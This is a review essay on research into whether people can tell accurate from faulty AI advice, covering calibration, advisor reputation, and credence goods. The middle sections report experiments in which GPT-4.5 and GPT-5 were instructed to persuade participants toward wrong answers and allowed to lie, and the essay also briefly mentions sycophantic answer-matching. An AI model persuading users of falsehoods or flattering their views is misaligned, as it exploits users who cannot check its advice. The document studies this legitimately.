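Participants overrode faulty answers almost three times as often as correct ones (20.2% against 7.3%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This supports the view that users can tell, but participants still failed to override about four out of five faulty answers. People with access to the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more faulty answers were not detectably less confident.

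Both readings are correct, because the first is about discrimination and the second is about how readily people accept advice of any kind. Shaw and Nave's participants had a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, d′ was 0.43 and c was 0.63. Shaw and Nave's participants therefore discriminated about as weakly as the others, but they were inclined to accept advice where the others were inclined to reject it. The comparison is rough, because Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before showing them the advice.

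These people probably still did better with the assistant than they would have alone. Averaged over its right and wrong answers, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with the 46% they would probably have solved without it. On these figures, access helps as long as the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But with a D this small, the benefit depends almost entirely on the assistant's accuracy, because users catch few of its errors.

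Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, gave every participant access to the assistant on six of the seven puzzles. One put half the participants under a 30-second limit. The other paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| Group | Followed correct answers | Followed faulty answers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.129 |
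| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.057 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.049 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.076 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.345 |

Without pay and feedback, D was never above 0.13, and under time pressure it was slightly negative. In the unpaid group of the third experiment, Shaw and Nave's statistical analysis showed no reliable difference between following correct and faulty answers (p = 0.84). This is surprising because the raw gap is about three times its standard error, so this group's results neither confirm nor refute the first result. The paid group was much better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Its members also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of the assistant.

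### What expertise changes

If people detect errors because of what they know, experts should detect more of them. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* with 223 dermatologists who had an average of 15 years' experience. Each doctor rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers simulated the AI's ratings and made five of them wrong. They told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate.

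For the cases in which doctor and AI disagreed, Küper and colleagues calculated how often a doctor switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (relative AI reliance) and how often a doctor kept a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance):

relative AI reliance = 139 / 1,384 = 10.0%
relative self-reliance = 487 / 569 = 85.6%

A doctor who ignored the AI completely would score 100% on the second measure, so it can be evidence of good judgment only when read together with the first. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a D of −0.04, which means the doctors were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice (14.4%) than a wrong answer for right advice (10.0%).

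The scoring may explain part of this. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. If a lesion is benign, a doctor who correctly rates it 20 has to move only 21 points to become wrong, while one who wrongly rates it 80 has to move 40 points to become right. The pictures the AI got wrong were also harder for the doctors, who, before seeing any advice, were right on 51% of them and 67% of the others.

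Küper and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from the weight of advice. The doctors moved further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The difference was statistically significant but very small (a tenth of a standard deviation), and right advice agreed more often with what the doctor already thought. On this evidence, the doctors had at most a slight ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

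Accepting every recommendation would have raised the doctors' accuracy from 64% to 79%, but their caution held it to 65%. In 1,245 cases, nearly a quarter of all decisions, a doctor kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. More experienced doctors trusted and followed the AI less, but they did not classify the lesions more accurately than their junior colleagues.

Two of the researchers had earlier given members of the public a similar task, assigning pictures of artworks to periods. The dermatologists kept more of their right answers than the public did, but accepted less of the AI's good advice. In this comparison, expertise mainly made people more reluctant to take the AI's advice. On the scale where Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers score −1.14, the dermatologists score about +1.17.

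These doctors had little to judge the advice by, because they saw no patient history and the AI gave a rating without a reason. A conversational advisor has to argue for its answer, and a false answer may be harder to defend than a true one.

### Learning who is reliable without seeing the answers

A user who can't tell which answers are wrong might still work out, over time, which advisor is better. Research on advice between people gives some reason to expect this. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Their explanation is that people discount advice relative to their own opinion and quickly form a view of each advisor's reputation, which may be easier to lose than to gain. If people treat chatbots the same way, one error they recognise could count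 for more than several good answers.

But people need some indication of who was right to judge an advisor's reputation. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) tested whether people can judge advisors without being shown the answers. Its 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which box held more dots, and marked how sure they were. One of four virtual advisors, each with a woman's photograph and recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the first answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half never learned whether any particular answer was right.

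Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use agreement as a substitute for the missing answers. If you are right with probability *a* and the advisor is right with probability *b*, and your errors are unrelated, then on a question with two options

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. A person with that accuracy will agree with the better advisors on 62% of decisions and with the worse ones on 54%. The gap in agreement between two advisors equals (2a − 1) times the gap in their accuracy, where a is the person's own chance of being right. For the same advisors, the gap in agreement is 16 percentage points on decisions where the person has a 90% chance of being right, and zero where the person is guessing. When judging advisors, a person who has some sense of when they are right should therefore pay most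 attention to advice on the decisions they feel sure about, a rule Pescetelli and Yeung call "agreement-in-confidence".

The participants who never heard the tone gave more weight to the more accurate advisors (p = 0.01) and to advisors who were always right when they said they were sure (p = 0.005). Their stated trust showed the same pattern, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 and 0.05). Participants who heard the tone did not do significantly better, although with 23 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The results also fit a simpler rule, in which people count how often an advisor agrees with them, regardless of their own confidence.

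This is evidence that people can tell advisors apart without ground-truth feedback, but the conditions were favourable because each participant met each advisor 100 times, on the same kind of question. Advisors A and B from the beginning are right on 90% and 60% of questions. A user who is right on 70% would agree with A on 66% of two-option questions and with B on 54%. The user would need about 260 questions with each advisor to detect that gap reliably by counting agreements. Taking confidence into account would reduce this number, but few people ask two chatbots so many comparable questions.

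The rule also fails when the advisor makes the same mistakes as the user. Pescetelli and Yeung find that people then overrate the advisor because it agrees with them. The faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were mistakes of this kind. A participant who had thought of ten cents would have heard the same answer from the assistant and taken the agreement as a good sign. An assistant that adjusts its answers to the user's opinion would also gain trust without becoming more accurate.

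### Do people detect only what they already know?

Skeptics can accept most of these findings and still object to the conclusion. They think people catch an error when they already know the answer or when the error is large, but catch very little otherwise. The participants in the security experiment noticed bad advice about locking a screen but mostly missed bad advice about antivirus software. Few people believed the false claim that heartburn is never dangerous, while many believed the milder error about the headache. Pescetelli and Yeung's formula implies the same about telling advisors apart, because a user who is guessing (*a* = 0.5) agrees equally often with a good advisor and a bad one.

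Shaw and Nave's data offer some support for this objection. Across their three experiments, people who overrode a faulty answer gave the right one 74% of the time, while those working without the assistant in the first experiment were right 46% of the time. Many who rejected the assistant's answer seem to have solved the puzzle themselves. The paid group's results fit this explanation too. On the one puzzle where they had no assistant, paid participants were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the unpaid group, so more of them could recognise a wrong answer.

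Of these experiments, Shaw and Nave's could most directly test the part of the objection about knowledge. Some people saw a right answer to a puzzle while others saw a wrong answer to the same puzzle, and the success rate of people who worked alone shows how hard each puzzle was. If the objection is right, participants should have overridden few faulty answers on the puzzles that hardly anyone solves unaided. The experiments can't test the part about gross errors, because every faulty answer was tempting.

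The dermatologist study can also test the effect of knowledge, since it recorded a first answer in every case. It shows that knowledge helps people keep a right answer, but that doctors who have misread a picture seldom recognise the right answer when the AI gives it. Denecke and Gabarron's published analysis can't settle whether the objection is right, because it tests whether people with higher health literacy trust the chatbot more overall. The objection predicts that their trust would differ more between accurate and inaccurate advice. The analysis also relies on people's own ratings of their literacy, and nobody rated how serious or obvious each error was.

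The dot task would allow a clean test of how people tell advisors apart, because the experimenter controls how much the participant knows. Pescetelli and Yeung kept all participants at about 71% correct. If they made the task so hard that participants were close to guessing, and still gave no feedback, the advisor who is right 80% of the time should lose its advantage over the one who is right 60% of the time.

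## The view that users can tell only when outcomes show them

On the third view, users learn which advisor is better by finding out how each one's advice turned out, and learn very little otherwise. The best evidence comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people talked with an advisor that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants couldn't judge the advisor by how often it agreed with them, because Jones and colleagues chose the opening questions so that everyone had got exactly half of them right. They could judge it only by feedback, if they received any, and by what they picked up from the conversation.

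### Five conversations with one advisor

Each participant answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Many questions had counterintuitive answers. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

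The researchers then picked five of the questions for the participant to discuss with the advisor. The first four were the two the participant had most confidently got right and the two they had most confidently got wrong. The advisor agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on the other two. A "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer all four times, a "mixed" one twice and an "unhelpful" one never.

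In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, this conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure about, and participants' answers to these questions were right about half the time. The advisor was therefore equally likely to be right in this conversation whatever its record, so the researchers could separate the effects of its record and its current argument.

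The advisor in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. It was told to persuade the participant to choose an assigned answer, and that it could lie. Participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. The conversations lasted about six messages. The advisor succeeded if the participant chose the assigned answer afterwards.

### With and without the correct answers

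The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second never did. The table shows how often the advisor succeeded in the final conversation.

| | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed an advisor with a perfect record 34 percentage points more often than one that had made four errors (p = 0.005). Without feedback, the difference was one percentage point. But even the students who had seen the advisor make four errors followed it 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched to the other answer about 40% of the time by chance.

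The two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. And when about nine in ten people follow every advisor, a good record can hardly raise the figure. To address both problems, the researchers in the third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and made the last question the one that each student had most confidently got right. The students' confidence in those answers averaged 95%. The advice on that question was always wrong. Half of the students had conversations with the advisor, while the others saw only a hint that named an answer and gave no reasons.

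| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Again, a conversational advisor's record had a large effect with feedback (p < 0.001) and no detectable effect without it (p = 0.35). A rough 95% confidence interval for the helpful advisor's advantage without feedback runs from −30 to +10 points. The students may have had a slight ability to tell the advisors apart, but far less than the 46 points that feedback produced. One advisor was always right and the other always wrong. If people can't tell those two apart, they will struggle with advisors that are right 90% and 60% of the time.

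Conversations were more persuasive than hints (42% against 17% overall), but on the main measure the advisor's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. So the students may have learned whether the advisor's answers were worth copying, as they would with any other indicator, rather than built up trust through rapport.

Feedback correctly taught students that they had a good advisor, but this also left them less able to resist its first error. Every student in the third experiment began the last conversation with a right answer. Two thirds of those who had seen the advisor proved right four times gave that answer up, compared with 38% of those who had talked with an equally accurate advisor but never saw the answers.

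Feedback seems to have helped people tell advisors apart, but not tell true answers from false ones. In the final conversations of the first experiment, the students followed 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones, a difference (D) of −0.06, which is not detectably different from zero. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before they talked to the advisor and 47% afterwards.

### Is trust lost or earned?

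Jones and colleagues concluded that trust starts high and "is lost rather than gained", although they had expected people to defer only after the advisor had proved itself. In the second experiment, people with no evidence about the advisor followed it nearly as often as people in the first experiment who knew it had a perfect record (about 89% against 95%). Bad outcomes had more effect: over the four opening conversations of the first experiment, the unhelpful advisor's success in disagreements fell from 56% to 35% and the mixed advisor's from 77% to 54%.

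The fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, directly tested whether a good record raises trust. The helpful advisor's success rate rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the change was not significant (p = 0.22). Jones and colleagues point out that this comparison was biased against finding a gain, because the advisor argued for a true answer in about 80% of the first conversations and half of the last ones. When they used only first conversations in which the truth of the advisor's answer was random, success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), but a third analysis was inconclusive (p = 0.098).

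The third experiment doesn't fit the slogan well. Compared with no feedback, seeing the advisor's errors lowered the unhelpful advisor's success from 48% to 21%, and seeing its right answers raised the helpful advisor's success from 38% to 67%. The gain is as large as the loss, and I roughly calculate that each is about three times its standard error.

Confidence probably explains the discrepancy. People who are unsure of their own answer follow almost any advisor, so a good record adds little. When they are sure, they resist advice at first, and a good record can increase their trust. But people mostly ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answer, so in ordinary use their high initial trust may matter more.

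### AI advisors and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults each talked with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. Nobody told them which kind of advisor they had. Across the five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. Those figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed from the start. In the final conversations, where the advisor always disagreed, people ended up with GPT-5's answer about 71% of the time and the human advisor's about 48%.

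Only GPT-5 gained from a good record. It succeeded in 90% of final conversations after four right answers and 55% after two. Human advisors succeeded in 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

The human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions, and in nearly half the conversations they had to defend an answer they had rejected. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback could show that such an advisor had the right answer, but the advisor's explanation would give people little reason to trust it. People thought that helpful humans and a helpful GPT-5 made errors about equally often (2.8 and 2.4 on a 7-point scale), but they were more willing to follow GPT-5's advice in a real situation (5.4 versus 4.3).

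Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI advisors. The experiment compared GPT-5 with untrained strangers who typed messages a quarter as long, so it provides little evidence about whether people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor or an accountant.

### The truth advantage

An advisor has a *truth advantage* if it succeeds more often when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. If false answers are harder to defend, users might catch an advisor's errors in conversation, without being shown the correct answer.

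Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements in which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones (p = 0.011). Using a statistical model, they estimated this advantage at about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident beforehand and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they already had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. People with a wrong answer gave it up almost as readily when they were sure of it (77%) as when they weren't (83%). This supports the sceptics who say that people catch only the errors they already know to be errors. General expertise didn't seem to help, however, since people who reported more study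 of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade.

Knowledge can't fully explain the advantage, because the advantage disappeared when the advice came as hints. In the opening rounds of the third experiment, students without feedback adopted 25% of the true hints they disagreed with and 32% of the false ones. In conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. Having to argue for a false answer may expose its weaknesses, at least to somebody confident enough to push back.

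The AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the pooled truth advantage falls from 10 points to 8 and is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

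GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the two questions that produced the most concessions. In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, it succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones (p = 0.06). Human advisors had a larger gap, 65% against 33% (p = 0.001). Jones and colleagues suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.27).

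These results may also overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because the true answer was usually the one the AI would have chosen itself. Perhaps models argue better for answers they would give anyway. When a chatbot makes an honest mistake, that answer is the false one, and users might then have no advantage at all. The results for human advisors hint at this. They succeeded 43% of the time in the final conversation when they defended a false answer they had chosen themselves, but only 26% of the time when they had originally chosen the true answer and had to argue against it.

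### Resisting an answer without doubting its source

In the third experiment, students without feedback resisted false answers in the opening conversations, where the unhelpful advisor won only 48% of its disagreements and the helpful one won 81%. By the last conversation, students with the unhelpful advisor should have had some reason to distrust it, but they followed it at least as often as the other students followed the helpful one. The second experiment had the same puzzling pattern.

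Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. To judge the advisor, people may need someone else to confirm that it was wrong.

A simpler explanation is that the unhelpful advisor didn't look very bad. It agreed with two of the student's wrong answers, which must have looked like good advice. It disputed two right answers and talked the student out of one of them on average. Without feedback, the student would think this advisor was right three times out of four. The helpful advisor agreed with two right answers and corrected about 1.6 of the two wrong ones, so the student would think it was right 3.6 times out of four. The true difference in accuracy was 100 percentage points, but the student saw a difference of about 16. Hardly anyone could detect a difference that small over four conversations,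 however well they reasoned about sources.

This explanation depends on people being confidently wrong as often as they are confidently right. The researchers arranged for this, but their questions were hard enough that it would have been nearly true anyway. Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. By Pescetelli and Yeung's formula, someone who is right 55% of the time would agree with a perfect advisor only 10 percentage points more often than with one that is always wrong. People are presumably right much more often about their own job or town, so they should recognize a bad advisor sooner on those subjects, because it would contradict what they know. Asking a chatbot about a familiar subject may therefore be a better test of it than these experiments suggest.

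### What participants said about the advisor

After the last conversation, participants rated the advisor on 7-point scales. Two of the ratings concern its quality most directly.

| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: would follow it in a real situation | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| With feedback: how often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| No feedback: would follow it in a real situation | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
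| No feedback: how often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With feedback, the ratings broadly followed the advisor's record. Without it, people still noticed that the helpful advisor made fewer errors than the other two (p < 0.01), but they saw no difference between one that had been wrong twice and one that had been wrong four times. Their willingness to follow the advisors didn't differ significantly.

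Students in the third experiment also showed some sensitivity without feedback, but in different ratings. They rated the unhelpful advisor as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it was wrong did not differ reliably. The ratings may reflect a vague awareness of poor advice, too weak to change what students did. Or students may have inferred the ratings from their own behaviour, judging an advisor less favourably because they remembered resisting it. Jones and colleagues consider both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

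People were worse at working out why an advisor was wrong. The survey asked how likely the advisor was to have made errors, and how likely it was to have been told to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, the unhelpful advisor scored 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction, and the two scores were just as close for the other advisors. Instruction was the true explanation, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told it to argue for a wrong answer.

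The distinction affects what a sensible person should do next. On a two-option question, an advisor that always argues for the wrong answer is as useful as a perfect one, because you can choose the opposite. An advisor that has made four honest mistakes might well be right the fifth time, so following it can be reasonable, especially when you would otherwise be guessing. This may partly explain why students rated the unhelpful advisor 2.5 out of 7 and then followed it 61% of the time.

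### How far the results reach

The advisors in these experiments were trying to persuade, and they always disagreed in the final conversation. An ordinary chatbot usually gives the answer its training makes likely, and it may admit uncertainty or back down when the user objects. Jones and colleagues used only GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and an August 2025 version of GPT-5. They did not pay participants for correct answers. Each participant had five short conversations in a single session, whereas a regular user might have hundreds over several years.

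The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used a broader group of adults, all of whom got feedback. The evidence that people can't tell advisors apart without feedback therefore comes only from students, while the evidence that they can with feedback comes from both groups.

Participants also got either an immediate, authoritative answer or nothing at all, while most real feedback falls somewhere in between. The word "only" in the third view is too strong, because Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned something about their advisors without feedback, although it took 100 meetings with each one. The experiments do establish that five conversations with a fluent advisor can teach people almost nothing about its accuracy if nobody shows them the answers. How much that matters depends on how often people find out the answers in ordinary life.

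### Advice as a credence good

Jones and colleagues argue that feedback from outcomes is rare, though they don't measure how often it occurs. People ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice come late. A job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice, and some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

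Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets for expert services. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his classes with petrol, clothes and wine. Everyone knows petrol's characteristics, buyers inspect clothes before they pay, and they judge wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it.

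Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer doesn't know what the car needs. If the car still won't start after the repair, the customer knows something is wrong, but if it runs, the customer can't tell whether the mechanic did the right job or replaced an engine that only needed adjusting. So customers can often detect *undertreatment*, which means getting less than they needed, but not *overtreatment*, which means getting more. They may not even know whether the mechanic did the work they were billed for.

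Knowledge of the subject seems to protect buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians' families may also differ from others in their health and preferences, but the gap fits the idea that surgeons find it harder to sell unnecessary operations to people who can judge whether they need them.

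Two more recent papers, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), apply the concept to AI. Both classify medical, financial and legal advice as credence goods and study what happens when language models supply such services.

The comparison is limited because most of this economics concerns experts who know the right answer and profit from hiding it. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), for example, shows that its model of such a market has no equilibrium without fraud. A chatbot that gives bad advice usually has no repair to sell and may just be wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside differences in experts' ability, which users of AI advice need to judge. Their account of what the customer can observe applies to AI advice, but their conclusions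 about cheating may not.

If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to ignore a symptom, the user may discover the mistake when the symptom gets worse. A chatbot that sends everybody to a doctor will seldom look wrong, because a patient who turns out to be healthy can always see the visit as a sensible precaution. Users who learn from outcomes would therefore come to distrust false reassurance more than false alarms.

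### Which advice can users check?

The feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments came at once, left no doubt about which answer was right, and bore directly on the advice. Real questions differ a good deal in all three respects. The entries in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Question | When does the outcome appear? | Is it clear? | Can the user attribute it to the advice? |
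|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this spreadsheet formula give an error? | Within minutes | Usually | Yes |
| How long should I roast this chicken? | The same day | Mostly | Mostly |
| Is this rash harmless? | In days or weeks | If it gets worse | Weakly, since many rashes clear up untreated |
| How should I word this job application? | In weeks | Yes | Hardly, since much else affects the decision |
| Which shares suit me? | In years | Partly, since good choices can lose money | Hardly, since the whole market moves |
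| Is this contract clause safe to sign? | Only if there is a dispute | Perhaps to a lawyer | Partly |
| Do I need a second antivirus program? | Perhaps never | No | No |

The first two rows show that feedback isn't rare everywhere. Jones and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of ChatGPT messages relate to paid work, and in some of that work users can see whether the answer works, as when a programmer runs the code. Even then the feedback may be partial, because a formula can stop giving an error and still calculate the wrong total.

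Poor attribution does more damage than one might expect. Suppose an advisor is right with probability *q*, and that a good outcome follows right advice with probability *g* and wrong advice with probability *h*. Then

P(good outcome) = qg + (1 − q)h

and the gap in good outcomes between two advisors is (g − h) times the gap in their accuracy. If the outcome always reveals whether the advice was right, g is 1 and h is 0. A user would then need about 32 questions with each advisor to have a good chance of detecting the difference between one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that good outcomes follow right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, as they might with job applications. The better advisor's users get good outcomes 58% of the time and the other's 52%, and the number of questions needed rises to nearly 1,100. Nobody applies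 for that many jobs with each of two chatbots.

Seeing more outcomes won't help users if the outcomes are misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. They retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease.

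Advice can create the same trap. If a chatbot warns that a colleague is hostile, the user may treat the colleague coldly and provoke the hostility. People never see some other outcomes. In one example from Hogarth and colleagues, a manager hires only people with high test scores and so never learns how the others would have performed. Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice never learns how it would have gone. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once hurt them and so never correct a bad first impression. A user who drops a good advisor after one unlucky answer will make that mistake.

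People can also learn an accurate lesson and apply it where it doesn't hold. Hogarth and colleagues warn that people tend to assume the setting in which they learn matches the setting in which they use what they learned. Chatbot users get most of their feedback on questions whose answers they can check, such as the spreadsheet formula, and may then trust the chatbot about the contract. In a study by Lit and colleagues, accurate directions raised one participant's trust in a chatbot that was giving him bad security advice. An advisor's record on checkable questions is good evidence about uncheckable ones only if the advisor is about equally accurate on both, and users usually can't find out whether it is.

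## What users go by when they cannot check the advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is safe to sign usually can't check the answer, but still has to decide whether to believe it. With a human advisor, people in this position look for signs that tend to accompany competence. A lawyer who knows the subject can explain the clause in detail, answers without much hesitation and sounds sure, while one who doesn't is more likely to give a short or halting answer. A language model can produce a fluent, detailed explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so these signs are much weaker evidence of competence in a chatbot.

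Bayes' rule shows how badly this can mislead people. A sign should raise the listener's belief only as far as it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds that the answer is right, given the sign = odds beforehand × P(sign | right) / P(sign | wrong)

Suppose a human advisor is right 60% of the time, and gives a detailed, confident explanation with 80% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. Someone who hears such an explanation should raise their estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 60% to 80%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time, but gives such an explanation with 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. Its explanation should raise the estimate only to 60.5%. A user who judges the chatbot as they would judge the human advisor will put the chance at 80% for nearly every answer.

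These numbers are invented, but researchers can test the argument's two claims, that such signs sway people and that they reveal little about whether a chatbot is right. Most experiments test only the first.

### Length and stated confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which 301 people saw questions with a language model's answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

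The researchers also measured the model's confidence, which participants never saw. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. On a trivia question, the researchers gave the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

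Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare the model's confidence with the participants' confidence in its answers. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers sort the judgments into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgments:

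ECE = Σ (judgments in band / all judgments) × |average confidence in band − share right in band|

If a user gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, the user is off by 30 percentage points. If the user gives ten others a 50% chance and four are right, the user is off by 10 points. The average error is 20 points, or 0.20. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the users' error and the model's.

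Good calibration isn't enough to catch mistakes. A user who gives every answer from a 60% accurate advisor a 60% chance has no calibration error, but can't tell any right answer from a wrong one. The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures this ability:

AUC = P(a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one)

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer gets a higher rating than every wrong one. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's AUC and the users'.

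| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If confidence is normally distributed, the participants' scores correspond to a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4, and the models' scores to a d′ of about 1. The participants' d′ is close to the 0.43 that Berger and colleagues' data give for people who received only a label or a probability. So the models' internal probabilities contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

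Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, mostly from overconfidence. The choice of questions probably made this worse. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, although low confidence was rare in the full set. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the chosen questions right, and participants could not have known that the selection was unusually hard. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend on the overall share of right answers, but a wide spread of model confidence may have raised the models' scores.

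In a further round, the models wrote nine kinds of explanation, one for each combination of three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words.

Participants believed an answer more when the explanation expressed more confidence, and also when it was longer. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. The extra words didn't help participants spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest ones. Short explanations also raised participants' confidence compared with the briefest ones, but the briefest ones gave no reasons, so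 that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In this round, the stated confidence was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when its internal probability is low. On these ratings, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use expressions of doubt that reflect the model's actual confidence, which the models' ordinary explanations had left out.

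Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't have a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

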